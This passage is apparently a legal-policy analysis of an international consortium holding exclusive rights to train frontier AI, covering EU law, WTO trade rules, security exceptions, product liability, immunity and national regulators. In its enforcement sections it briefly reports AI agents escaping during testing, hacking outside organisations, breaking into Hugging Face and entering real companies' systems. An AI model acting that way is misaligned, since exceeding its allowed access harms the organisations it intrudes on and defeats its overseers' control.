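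A government that thinks a draft EU criminal law would damage the foundations of its criminal justice system can suspend the procedure and send the draft to the EU's national leaders. If they fail to agree, at least nine member states can go ahead without the others. Denmark does not take part in EU criminal law, so it would create the offences in its own law only if it chose to or if the consortium treaty required it.

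Administrative fines could start much sooner than criminal penalties, because an EU regulation applies without national legislation and the AI Office could impose the fines itself. Lawmakers would have to coordinate the fines with criminal cases, since the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence. The European Public Prosecutor's Office could not prosecute violations under its current powers, which cover crimes against the EU's budget. Extending those powers requires a unanimous decision by the national leaders.

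### Exclusive rights and competition law

Article 106 of the TFEU allows member states to give an organisation exclusive rights, but they may not use those rights to avoid the EU's other rules, including those on competition. The Court has struck down monopolies that went further than their purpose required. Germany once gave its public employment office the sole right to recruit for other employers, although the office could not find enough executives for them. In 1991 the Court ruled that a state breaks EU law if it creates a monopoly that plainly cannot meet demand. Two years later, in a case about a courier service in Liège, it held that a postal monopoly could not cover separate services that the post office did not need to stay solvent.

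A member state that gave the consortium exclusive rights would therefore have a stronger legal position if it reserved only frontier training, left smaller models to the market, and ensured that customers could get access to the consortium's models on reasonable terms. If the EU legislature granted the rights instead, Article 106 would probably not apply directly, and challengers would have to rely more on the Charter.

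Safety would be the main justification, and the Court has accepted similar arguments for gambling monopolies. But it also expects governments to be consistent. In 2010 it told German judges they could reject a state betting monopoly if the operator advertised heavily to increase its profits while the authorities let more addictive games spread. A consortium that claimed an exclusive right on safety grounds and then marketed its models aggressively would face the same objection.

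Competition rules apply only to economic activity. In 1994 the Court held that they did not cover Eurocontrol, the international organisation for air traffic control, because it was exercising public powers. A consortium's inspections and safety tests might be exempt for the same reason, but selling access to its models would not be. If it sold access, money from national budgets could count as state aid, which the Commission would have to approve.

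### A separate treaty

The member states could avoid stretching the EU's existing powers by founding a separate community for AI, as they did for atomic energy with Euratom. Its treaty could give the community an exclusive right to train frontier models, its own inspectors and the power to join a global consortium. Every founding member would have to ratify the treaty, so it would be no quicker than a mixed agreement, but it would settle in advance who held which powers.

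An AI treaty would probably have to mention the armed forces in order to cover them. The Euratom treaty has no general clause that excludes defence, and in the early 2000s the Commission demanded information from Britain about radioactive waste from a Royal Navy reactor in Greenwich. But the Court ruled in 2005 that the treaty did not cover military activities, partly because it reasoned that the founders would surely have set out special rules for them if they had meant to include them.

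A smaller group of member states could also go first by signing a separate treaty. In 2012 Britain and the Czech Republic refused to sign a treaty on budget discipline, so the other 25 governments concluded it outside EU law. It needed ratification by only twelve of the countries that used the euro to take effect, so no single parliament could block it. The same year, the Court let the euro countries set up a rescue fund by separate treaty because this did not interfere with the EU's own powers or rules.

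Under the ERTA principle, once the EU has set a training limit, a group of member states cannot agree on a different one among themselves and with other countries. Governments that wanted a separate AI community would have to found it before the EU legislated, or persuade the EU to leave room for it in the new law.

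## World Trade Organization rules and an exclusive developer

A training monopoly that American and European courts upheld could still break trade law. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members include the United States, China and the EU, administers treaties that limit how governments treat foreign goods, services and companies. Only governments can bring WTO cases, and a country outside the consortium would have the strongest motive. It might complain that a consortium member had barred that country's companies from selling training services, refused to accept its frontier models, cut off its supply of chips, or unfairly favored the consortium.

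### Whether AI is a good or a service

The WTO's General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and its *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS, 1995) covers services, including those that a company supplies from abroad over a network. Chips are plainly goods, and access to a model on a foreign server looks like a service, but a model can also be imported inside a robot or a medical device. IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* notes that software bought online is not subject to tariffs, while the same software on an imported computer raises the value on which tariffs are charged. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, treats the classification of generative AI as unresolved.

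The classification matters because GATT's prohibition on most import and export bans covers all goods, while the strictest GATS rules cover only the service sectors that a country has listed in its schedule of commitments. Zhang explains in *Covered or not covered* that GATS does not define services or require governments to use a particular classification of them. Most governments based their schedules on a list drawn up for the trade talks of the early 1990s. That list includes data processing and other computer services but not AI.

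A government would probably lose if it argued that it never promised to admit foreign frontier models. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered music sold online. By the same reasoning, answering a customer's questions from a remote server is a computer service, even if nobody foresaw the technology. The United States and the EU both opened computer services to foreign suppliers with few limits.

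### Market access and equal treatment

Article XVI of GATS forbids a country from limiting the number of suppliers in the sectors it has listed in its schedule, and gives monopolies as an example. A law that let only the consortium sell frontier models would be such a limit, and so would a ban on foreign models. The United States had not realised that its schedule covered gambling, but in 2005 the Appellate Body ruled against American laws that stopped a company in Antigua from offering online gambling, because a total ban amounts to a quota of zero.

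A limit on training is harder to classify. Suppose a foreign cloud company offers to train large models for local customers, and the law forbids any run above 10^25 FLOP. The government could call this an ordinary safety rule, which GATS treats more leniently. It could also argue that computation is an input, and cite a footnote under which the ban on output quotas "does not cover measures of a Member which limit inputs". The cloud company's government would reply that the law sets a quota of zero for large training runs. The footnote gives the training limit a decent defence, but it does not apply to the separate rule against monopolies.

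Article XVII of GATS also requires a country to treat foreign suppliers in its listed sectors at least as well as its own. A consortium founded by treaty might not count as any country's own supplier, so a member could argue that it treats domestic and foreign companies equally by excluding both.

The other rule, most-favoured-nation treatment, is harder to avoid because it applies to almost all services, listed or not. A country must treat services from any WTO member at least as well as "like" services from anywhere else. If the consortium's servers are in Canada, a member that admits the consortium's models but refuses models from India favours Canadian services over Indian ones. The member might reply that a model built under international inspection is not "like" a private one. WTO panels have said little about likeness in services, so it is hard to predict whether that argument would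 succeed.

Governments have more freedom when they buy AI for themselves. GATS exempts purchases for governmental purposes from its rules on market access and equal treatment, so a defence ministry could use only the consortium's models unless its government had promised otherwise in the WTO's separate agreement on procurement. GATS also excludes services that governments supply neither commercially nor in competition with anyone. A consortium might qualify if it gave its models away, but would not if it charged for access.

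### Notice and compensation for a new monopoly

GATS allows a country to create a monopoly in a sector it has already opened. Article VIII requires the country to notify the WTO at least three months before the monopoly takes effect. Any WTO member that stands to lose can then ask to negotiate compensation. Each consortium member would grant the exclusive right in its own territory, so each would have to notify the WTO itself unless the EU did so for its member states.

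Compensation normally means opening other markets. If foreign companies were selling $2 billion of frontier AI a year in a country, that country might have to offer all WTO members access of similar value in other markets. After losing the gambling case, the United States withdrew its commitment and offered the EU and others new access to markets that included warehousing and technical testing. If negotiations fail, the affected country can go to arbitration. The government must not start the monopoly until it has provided the compensation the arbitrators require. If it starts the monopoly anyway, the affected country may withdraw benefits of equivalent value.

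Compensation settles the market access commitment, but the country must still give most-favoured-nation treatment and supervise the monopoly. For example, if the consortium sold hospital software as well as models, Article VIII would require the country to stop the consortium from abusing its monopoly to exclude foreign software companies from a market the country had opened.

The three-month notice period is nearly long enough for a large training run, so governments should not wait until it ends to ban private training. They could impose the ban immediately and give the consortium its exclusive right to sell later.

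### Chip exports

Article XI of GATT forbids export bans and restrictions, including those that work through licences. Article I requires governments to treat exports to all WTO members alike. A rule that allowed large chip exports only to countries with an AI implementing law would appear to break both.

Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, is less certain, because no panel has decided whether export controls imposed for security reasons break these articles. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences, and the other governments rejected its complaint by 17 votes to one without examining whether the licences discriminated. South Korea brought a similar case against Japan in 2019 but withdrew it in 2023.

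Two other rulings are more useful for drafting an AI treaty. In a case about Indian import licences, a panel held that a licence requirement is a restriction if officials may refuse the licence. In a later case about Chinese raw materials, a panel accepted that a government may use licences to carry out a restriction that an exception already permits, as long as the licences don't add to the restriction by giving officials undefined discretion. A consortium treaty should therefore list the exact conditions for a chip licence.

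### The general exceptions

Both treaties allow measures necessary to protect human life or health. GATS also allows measures necessary for public order, if there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Neither treaty lets a government use these exceptions for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection of its own industry.

The main dispute would be whether a monopoly is necessary. An excluded country could propose a less restrictive alternative, such as admitting any model that passes strict tests. As in an American free-speech case, the consortium member would then need evidence that additional developers are dangerous even under strict rules. Refusing a foreign model also would not stop its developer from training it, although losing customers might make the next training run harder to finance.

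Consistency would be a problem too. The Appellate Body accepted that the American gambling laws were necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost, because another American law seemed to let domestic companies take bets on horse races remotely. A government that refused foreign frontier models but let its own companies keep selling older ones would be open to the same criticism. Letting owners keep their existing models would reduce compensation for property, but it could weaken the government's defence at the WTO.

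Governments may also want to refuse foreign AI for economic reasons. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* predicts that they will restrict trade to protect workers, and finds that many such measures are either prohibited under WTO rules or of uncertain legality. If ministers defended the monopoly at home as a way to save jobs, the complainant would quote them as evidence that the safety argument was a pretext.

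### The security exceptions

Article XXI of GATT lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials or trade in arms and military supplies, or is taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. GATS has a similar exception.

A WTO panel first ruled on these provisions in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. From 2016 Russia let Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan cross its territory only from Belarus and under seal, and it later banned some of them altogether. WTO (2019), the panel's report, records that Russia did not answer Ukraine's main legal arguments and argued only that the panel had no power to judge the case because Russia had invoked the exception. The panel found that it did have this power, but it decided in Russia's favour because relations between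 the two countries plainly amounted to an emergency.

| Report | What the state could decide for itself | What the panel decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019) | Its security interests and, in good faith, what was necessary to protect them | Whether there was an emergency, and whether the measures could plausibly protect those interests | Russia won |
| Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights (2020) | The same | Whether each measure had a plausible link to security | Saudi Arabia won on stopping Qatari companies from enforcing their rights, and lost on refusing to prosecute pirates of Qatari broadcasts |
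| US steel and aluminium duties (2022) | What was necessary, but only in a real emergency | Whether there was an emergency | The United States lost |
| US origin marking (2022) | The same | Whether the situation was grave enough | The United States lost |

The origin-marking case concerned an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China". The United States defended the rule by citing China's suppression of rights in Hong Kong. The panel took the concern seriously but required a "breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations, which it did not find because trade between the two sides had largely continued.

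The military heading may be easier to satisfy because it doesn't require an emergency. Jaffe thinks it is the best American defence for chip controls on China, since the Chinese military has obtained commercial Nvidia chips, but no panel has yet decided a case under it. The heading would suit a consortium less well, because a ban on exports to all non-members would include countries whose armed forces pose no threat. The GATS version covers only services for "provisioning a military establishment", which hardly describes a public chatbot. A consortium member would therefore find it easier to defend a chip ban than a ban on foreign models.

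### The American view that states judge for themselves

The United States maintains that the security exception is self-judging, meaning that a government's decision to invoke it ends the case. In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), it asks WTO members to adopt this view as an official interpretation. A panel would then only note that a government had invoked the exception, according to IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026).

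American lawyers argue that trade experts have no legal standard for judging what a country needs for its security. The wording "it considers" partly supports this. In the Russian case, Ukraine made the main counterargument that, under this reading, a government accused of breaking the rules would decide the outcome itself. The panels' compromise fits the text better, since the three headings would serve little purpose if nobody could check whether a measure fell under one of them.

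An official interpretation of WTO rules needs the votes of three-quarters of the members, but they nearly always decide by consensus. According to Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026), the wider reform talks had, as of late October, produced many ideas but little prospect of agreement.

The American view could also hurt American companies. If the United States stayed outside a consortium, any member could refuse American frontier models on security grounds, and the United States could challenge the refusal only by arguing against its own position.

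### A dispute over a refused model

Suppose country A belongs to the WTO and the consortium, while country B belongs only to the WTO. A company in B sells access to a frontier model over the internet. Without notifying the WTO, A passes a law that allows only the consortium to sell frontier models within its borders.

B asks for talks, and after 60 days without a settlement it requests a panel. A can block the first panel request, as the United States did with Brazil's in November 2026 in a dispute over tariffs, but it can't block the second.

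A argues that its schedule, which lists data processing, does not cover frontier AI. The panel rejects this, following the ruling on online music. It finds that A, without notice or compensation, has created a monopoly in a sector it had opened, and that A treats services from B worse than the consortium's services from another country.

A next relies on the general exception for measures that protect human life, and shows that frontier models can help people make biological weapons. B offers to let A's inspectors test the model made by B's company before every release. A replies that tests can't rule out every danger, but it has let one of its own companies keep selling a frontier model that predates the ban. The panel finds that A has discriminated without a good reason.

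A's remaining defense is the security exception. A may decide that AI threatens its essential interests, but A and B still have normal diplomatic and commercial relations, so there is no emergency of the kind the earlier panels required, and B wins. The outcome could differ if A had also withdrawn its own company's model, or if somebody in B had used the model to attack A's hospitals and relations had collapsed.

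### The same dispute under a Security Council resolution

If the UN Security Council had ordered every state to exclude frontier models trained outside the consortium before A passed its law, A could rely on a separate exception in both trade treaties. It covers action that a state takes "in pursuance of its obligations under the United Nations Charter" to maintain peace and security. A would not need to prove an emergency or show that its law was the least restrictive option. It would win, provided its law went no further than the resolution required.

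This exception lacks the words "it considers", so a panel could check whether the obligation exists. A resolution that only called on states to be careful with foreign models would probably not be enough. One that copied Resolution 1540 might not be enough either, since it would not require A to refuse a model whose training run B's government had authorised. A would then have to rely on the other exceptions. The resolution should therefore state expressly that governments must refuse unauthorised models and stop chip exports to the people who train them.

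### The Montreal Protocol and conflict diamonds

Other treaties have used trade bans against countries that stayed outside. The Montreal Protocol made its members stop importing ozone-damaging chemicals from non-members and later stop exporting to them. No country challenged these bans at the WTO or under GATT before it. The bans gave governments a reason to join, and eventually every state did, so no non-members remained to bring a challenge.

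Jaffe notes that, under WTO guidance, a government must justify such restrictions under a WTO rule even if another treaty requires them. A consortium treaty would therefore not be a defence by itself. The Montreal Protocol strengthened its members' position by letting a non-member trade as if it had joined, provided it could show that it met the same limits. An AI treaty could do this for chips by allowing exports to any country that banned private frontier training and admitted inspectors. It could not do this for frontier models, because the monopoly forbids a second developer.

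The Kimberley Process took the more cautious route of seeking a waiver, which is formal permission to depart from WTO rules. Since 2003 its participants have refused to trade rough diamonds with countries outside its certification scheme, which aims to keep rebel groups from using diamonds to finance wars. Several participants requested the waiver, and WTO members granted it in 2003 and have extended it since. It covers the GATT rules on discrimination and quantitative restrictions. Governments said they wanted it for legal certainty and left open whether they needed it.

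A waiver would be the safest protection for an AI consortium, and it would have to cover both GATT and GATS. It formally needs the support of three-quarters of WTO members, but in practice one determined government can usually prevent a consensus. A waiver would be easy to get if only a few small countries stayed outside the consortium, and very hard if the United States or China did. Members of an AI monopoly would be asking for permission to protect a single seller that they owned, whereas the Montreal Protocol and the Kimberley Process let every participating country keep its own producers.

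### What a ruling could achieve

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new members, accusing the body of inventing obligations that members never accepted. On November 24, 2026, Colombia proposed for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, that the WTO start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

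A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to a court that is unable to hear the case, and the panel's report never becomes binding. Saudi Arabia and the United States both did this, so the Russian report is the only one of the four that the WTO formally adopted. Country A could do the same if it lost to B. If both countries had joined the interim arrangement that some members use for appeals, arbitrators would hear A's appeal and the result would be binding. China, the EU, Japan and Britain have joined the arrangement, but the United States has not.

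China's case against American chip controls has not reached a panel. China requested talks in December 2022 and has expanded its complaint several times, most recently in January 2025. The US Trade Representative's page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case as pending. The National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* pointed out in December 2022 that the United States could nullify any ruling by appealing it. China also controls exports of its own technology, so a broad ruling in its favour could be used against it.

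Even a binding ruling would not strike down a national law or compensate the excluded company for past losses. If the losing government did nothing, the WTO could authorise the winning government to retaliate up to a set value. In the gambling case, that value was $21 million a year for Antigua, far too little to make the United States reopen its market. A small country shut out by the consortium could expect a similar outcome.

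A large excluded country might retaliate without waiting for WTO authorization. In December 2024, China responded to new American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military and electronic uses. A consortium that excluded a country with such leverage would face a greater risk from a shortage of chip materials than from a WTO panel.

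## National regulators and the consortium's own models

Even after a country joined the consortium and settled its trade disputes, its banks, hospitals and ordinary people would use the consortium's models, and some of those models would make mistakes. Existing law mostly assumes that a company sold the model, that the company has competitors, and that a regulator can fine it. An international body with the only frontier models might fit none of these assumptions.

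Hausenloy and colleagues give regulators little guidance. Their consortium would begin by sharing scientific results, such as medical discoveries, and later offer general-purpose systems for member states to deploy. Each product would need a safety check before release, but they don't say who would do it, and they don't discuss who would pay for harm. They also want to cut the consortium's facility off from the internet, so another organisation might have to run the models for customers.

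### Three ways to divide the work

If national law applied in full, each member state would treat the consortium like any other developer. Regulators could demand its documents, fine it and ban its models, and courts could award damages against it. This would give the public the most protection, but the consortium could face contradictory orders from dozens of governments. One country's privacy regulator might tell it to delete records that another country's safety regulator had told it to keep.

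Under certification, an international office would test each model and approve it for all members, and states would regulate only what people did with it. A health ministry could keep the model out of operating theatres but could not demand changes to it. States could regulate these uses through ControlAI's application licence. Most countries without a frontier developer already concentrate on uses. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied cover what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

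Under licensed distribution, the consortium would supply its models to companies founded under each member's law. These companies would sell access to the public and answer to local regulators and courts. A government could license several of them to give customers some choice of price and service, though they would all sell the same models.

### What European law already covers

The EU's AI Act would apply to the consortium, at least on paper. *Article 3*, reproduced online by the European Commission, defines a provider to include any "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a general-purpose model and markets it under its own name, even free of charge. *Article 2*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts international organisations only when they use AI to cooperate with European police or courts. If the consortium only gave its models to governments for public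 services, it might argue that it was not engaged in a "commercial activity", which the definition of marketing requires. That argument would probably fail once the consortium charged banks for its models.

All providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training material. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks such as loss of control and help with biological weapons.

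The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a sequence in which the office demands documents, tests the model, with access to its source code if necessary, and then requests changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, those requests can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Under the Commission's *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

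These fines would have little effect on the consortium. If its members funded it and it sold nothing, it would have no turnover, so the maximum fine would be €15 million. That is less than 0.3% of what Abecassis and colleagues project the leading training run will cost in 2028. European governments would also pay part of the fine themselves.

The AI Office has begun to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that in September a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's runaway agents, said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first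 enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) noted doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. This gap would matter more under a monopoly than it does now, because a cautious consortium might keep its strongest models in testing for years.

People harmed may also be able to sue the developer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive treats AI as a product and makes developers liable as manufacturers without proof of fault, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The victim still has to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the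 victim can sue the importer.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it would help a patient who received the wrong dose but not somebody who was refused a loan.

### Chinese filing and American consumer law

In China, every AI service for the public must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. More than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025, and products must display their filing numbers, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should answer at least 90% of sampled test questions acceptably and refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse. The provider is responsible for the model's output and training data, and the administration can fine, suspend or blacklist the provider.

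Licensed distribution would fit this system well, because a Chinese company could file the consortium's model and add whatever filters the authorities required. The other members would find full national law harder to accept, because the tests cover political content and the consortium itself would have to train a model that satisfied Chinese censors or stay out of the country.

The filing rules apply to services for the public, so a Chinese bank that used the model only to assess loan applications would not have to file it. The bank would answer to the financial regulator instead. China's personal information law also lets customers ask for an explanation of important automated decisions and refuse decisions that a computer makes alone.

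The United States has no federal statute on developers' liability for AI, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use existing law to act against unfair or deceptive business practices of almost any kind. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

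The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can obtain an order and fine the company for breaking it. Such an order can effectively take a system out of use. After its facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in 2023 to stop using the technology for security for five years and to delete the images and the algorithms built from them.

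The FTC might have no such power over the consortium. The FTC Act covers persons, partnerships and corporations, and defines a corporation as a body that does business for its own or its members' profit. A safety organisation founded by governments might not qualify, in which case Congress would have to name it in the statute. A licensed distributor would be an ordinary company, so the Act would plainly cover it. Banks are exempt and answer to banking regulators.

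### A bank that wrongly refuses loans

Suppose that in 2028 a European bank uses a consortium model to assess loan applications. In March an update causes the model to count gaps between freelance jobs as missed payments. Over ten weeks, the bank refuses 6,000 people who should each have received a five-year loan of €15,000 at 7% interest. They borrow elsewhere at 10%, which costs each of them about €1,300 more, or about €7.8 million in total.

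The year matters because the AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, and EU lawmakers have postponed the rules for such systems to December 2, 2027. From then on, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur Parl and Council* requires a bank to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it uses AI to judge creditworthiness. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a rejected applicant can also demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision. BEUC, a consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge a mistaken refusal without an explanation. The bank must provide it, but may not know why the March update changed its results.

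| | Full national law | Certification | Licensed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must give regulators documents | The bank and the consortium | The bank | The bank and the distributor |
| Who can stop the harm | The bank's supervisor at that bank, the Commission across the EU | The bank's supervisor at that bank, the certifier everywhere | The bank's supervisor at that bank, the Commission by an order to the distributor |
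| Whom regulators can fine | The bank and the consortium | The bank | The bank and the distributor |
| Whom borrowers can sue | The bank, and the consortium if it has no immunity | The bank | The bank and the distributor |

If national law applied in full, the bank's supervisor would demand the bank's records and the Commission would demand the consortium's. The consortium could not avoid the request by having an unusual legal form, because Article 91 of the EU AI Act requires the people authorised to represent a provider without legal personality to answer the request.

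The Commission would be unlikely to recall a frontier model over one bank's mistake. But if there were only one frontier developer, other banks would probably have installed the same update. If a hundred banks of this size had done so, they would wrongly refuse 600,000 people. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread at scale, so the Commission would then have a much better case for acting against the model itself.

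National supervisors may be slower. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for AI enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

Under certification, the supervisor could make the bank stop and fine it. The bank would reply that it had used an approved model according to the instructions. The international certifier would hold the evidence, and it would have no duty to share it with the supervisor unless the treaty gave national authorities a right to see its files.

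A certificate could also prevent lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred state-law claims against the manufacturer of a catheter that had burst during a heart procedure, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device. By contrast, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, would give AI developers no immunity for complying with a federal safety regime, and not even a presumption in their favour. A certification treaty should adopt this rule. It should also separate the certifier from the consortium, which would otherwise approve its own products, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission promoted the reactors it regulated.

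Under licensed distribution, regulators and borrowers would deal with a local company that had no immunity. The AI Act defines a provider as somebody who developed a model or had it developed. That may not cover a distributor, so the law should state that the distributor takes on a provider's duties. The licence should also require the distributor to keep test results and a record of every update, because it can only hand over documents it has. The distributor would also need compulsory insurance, because it might be only a sales office without the money to pay borrowers who win a lawsuit against it.

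In each arrangement the borrowers would probably sue the bank first. Few people would go to court over €1,300, but EU law lets consumer organisations bring one case for all the borrowers. The case would probably rely on data protection law, since the European Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. An American lender would have to give each rejected applicant the main reasons for the refusal, and it would break that rule if it cited missed payments that never happened.

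The bank would then want to recover its losses from its supplier. Companies normally settle by contract who bears such losses, but a sole supplier can refuse any contract that makes it pay, and the bank can't buy elsewhere. National law should therefore give customers a right to recover these losses, and bar the supplier from excluding that right by contract.

### Immunity from suit

Governments usually give international organisations immunity from lawsuits, and often protect their offices and files from searches. The consortium's treaty would therefore determine whether national law applied to it in full, because an immune consortium could ignore the Commission's requests and the borrowers' claims.

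The main American precedent concerns a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the World Bank Group, lent $450 million for the plant. Local farmers and fishermen, including Budha Ismail Jam, sued the IFC in Washington over pollution from the plant. The IFC claimed almost complete immunity. In *Jam v. IFC* (2019), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that a 1945 statute gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have today, and foreign governments can be sued over some of their commercial activities. Jam still lost, because lower courts later decided that the case was essentially about conduct in India.

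If the consortium had sold its model to an American bank, borrowers in Ohio would have a stronger claim than Jam, since the sale and the loan refusals would both have happened in the United States. But the Court also noted that an organisation's founding treaty can give it wider immunity, and the consortium's lawyers would surely ask for that.

Member states could waive the consortium's immunity for anything it sells and keep immunity for inspections and diplomatic work. If they refused, they should at least set up a tribunal for claims. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted Germany's grant of immunity to the European Space Agency partly because the workers who wanted to sue had other ways to pursue their complaint. European judges might be less willing to respect the consortium's immunity if the people it harmed had no other way to bring a claim.

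### Nuclear liability as a model

A frontier model might also cause losses that no distributor could insure, for example by helping someone shut down a country's hospitals. Nuclear law has dealt with this problem since the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. Under these treaties, the operator of a nuclear plant must have insurance and is liable for an accident without proof of fault. Victims can't sue the companies that designed or supplied the plant, and they normally bring their claims in the country where the accident happened.

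Many countries also cap what the operator has to pay. Since 2022, the Paris Convention has required its members to set the operator's liability at €700 million or more for an ordinary plant, and Germany and Switzerland have no cap. A cap can fall far short of the damage. Japan does not cap liability, and compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has passed ¥10 trillion, dozens of times the Paris minimum.

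For AI, the treaty would have to define who the operator is. If drafters copied the nuclear rule literally, the bank or distributor would be the operator and the consortium would be the protected supplier, although only the consortium could have prevented the faulty update. It would make more sense to direct claims for catastrophic harm to the consortium, with its member states guaranteeing payment, and to leave ordinary losses such as the refused loans to ordinary law, since claims of €7.8 million do not need a cap.

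Critics of liability caps argue that caps weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But if a cap limits the consortium's liability to $1 billion, the measure saves the consortium only $10 million in expected payments. An organisation that considered only its own costs would not buy it.

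Defenders of liability caps can answer that nuclear operators also have to obey safety regulators, and that they lose their plant if it has an accident. The treaty could also remove the cap whenever the consortium had broken a safety rule. But liability would probably be a weak incentive for a monopoly even without a cap, since the consortium could recover the damages from customers who had no alternative, or from its members' taxpayers. Caps are acceptable only if somebody else can make the consortium careful, and regulators would have to do most of this.

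### Regulating a sole supplier

A regulator's strongest threat is to ban a product, and the threat works best when customers can buy another one. The day after the American order of June 2026 took Anthropic's two models offline, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a rival and promised that no border would restrict access to it. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that foreign governments and companies learned from the episode that depending on American AI is a risk. If a consortium's model went offline, users could fall back on older models, but they would have no other frontier developer to switch to.

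A regulator that withdrew the model might disrupt hospitals, banks and tax offices on the same day, and all of them would complain to the minister. The minister's government would also part-own the consortium. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to plan how they would leave a critical technology supplier without disrupting their services, but few banks could write a credible plan for leaving the only supplier of frontier models.

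Regulators would also know much less about the models than the consortium did. The EU unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 and notes that there are very few independent experts to hire. The consortium would worsen this shortage by employing many of them.

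Regulators already depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a security test. Competing developers and their customers have reasons to expose one another's failures, but a monopoly would remove the competitors.

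### Guaranteed testing and a right to refuse

The treaty could guarantee each member's regulators access to every new model and major update for a fixed period before release, perhaps 60 days. The weights could stay on the consortium's servers, because many useful tests only require asking the model questions and reading its answers. The EU already has a procedure for such testing. Rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026 cover evaluations through a programming interface, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

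In the loan case, a banking supervisor could keep 10,000 old applications and run them through both versions of the model. An update that wrongly refused another 2% of applicants would change 200 decisions, and the supervisor could ask why before any customer was harmed. Supervisors should keep the test cases secret so that the consortium cannot train the model on them. Small countries could share a testing office or accept a neighbour's results.

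Testers looking for dangerous abilities would need more than this, including versions of the model without safeguards and the chance to retrain it slightly. They would have to work at the consortium's site, under the same security rules as its staff.

Each member should also have the right to refuse a model, even one the consortium's certifier has approved. In aviation, for example, China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash, in March 2019, two days before the United States, whose regulator had certified the aircraft. The two crashes killed 346 people. If the American regulator alone had been able to ground the aircraft, China would have had to wait for it to act.

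Other consortium members might fear that a government would use its right of refusal to extract favours, such as a larger share of the profits. They could require written reasons and let a tribunal review them while the refusal stayed in force. A refusal would mostly hurt users in the country that made it, which should discourage frivolous refusals. The treaty should also state that a refusal does not breach the members' trade obligations to one another.

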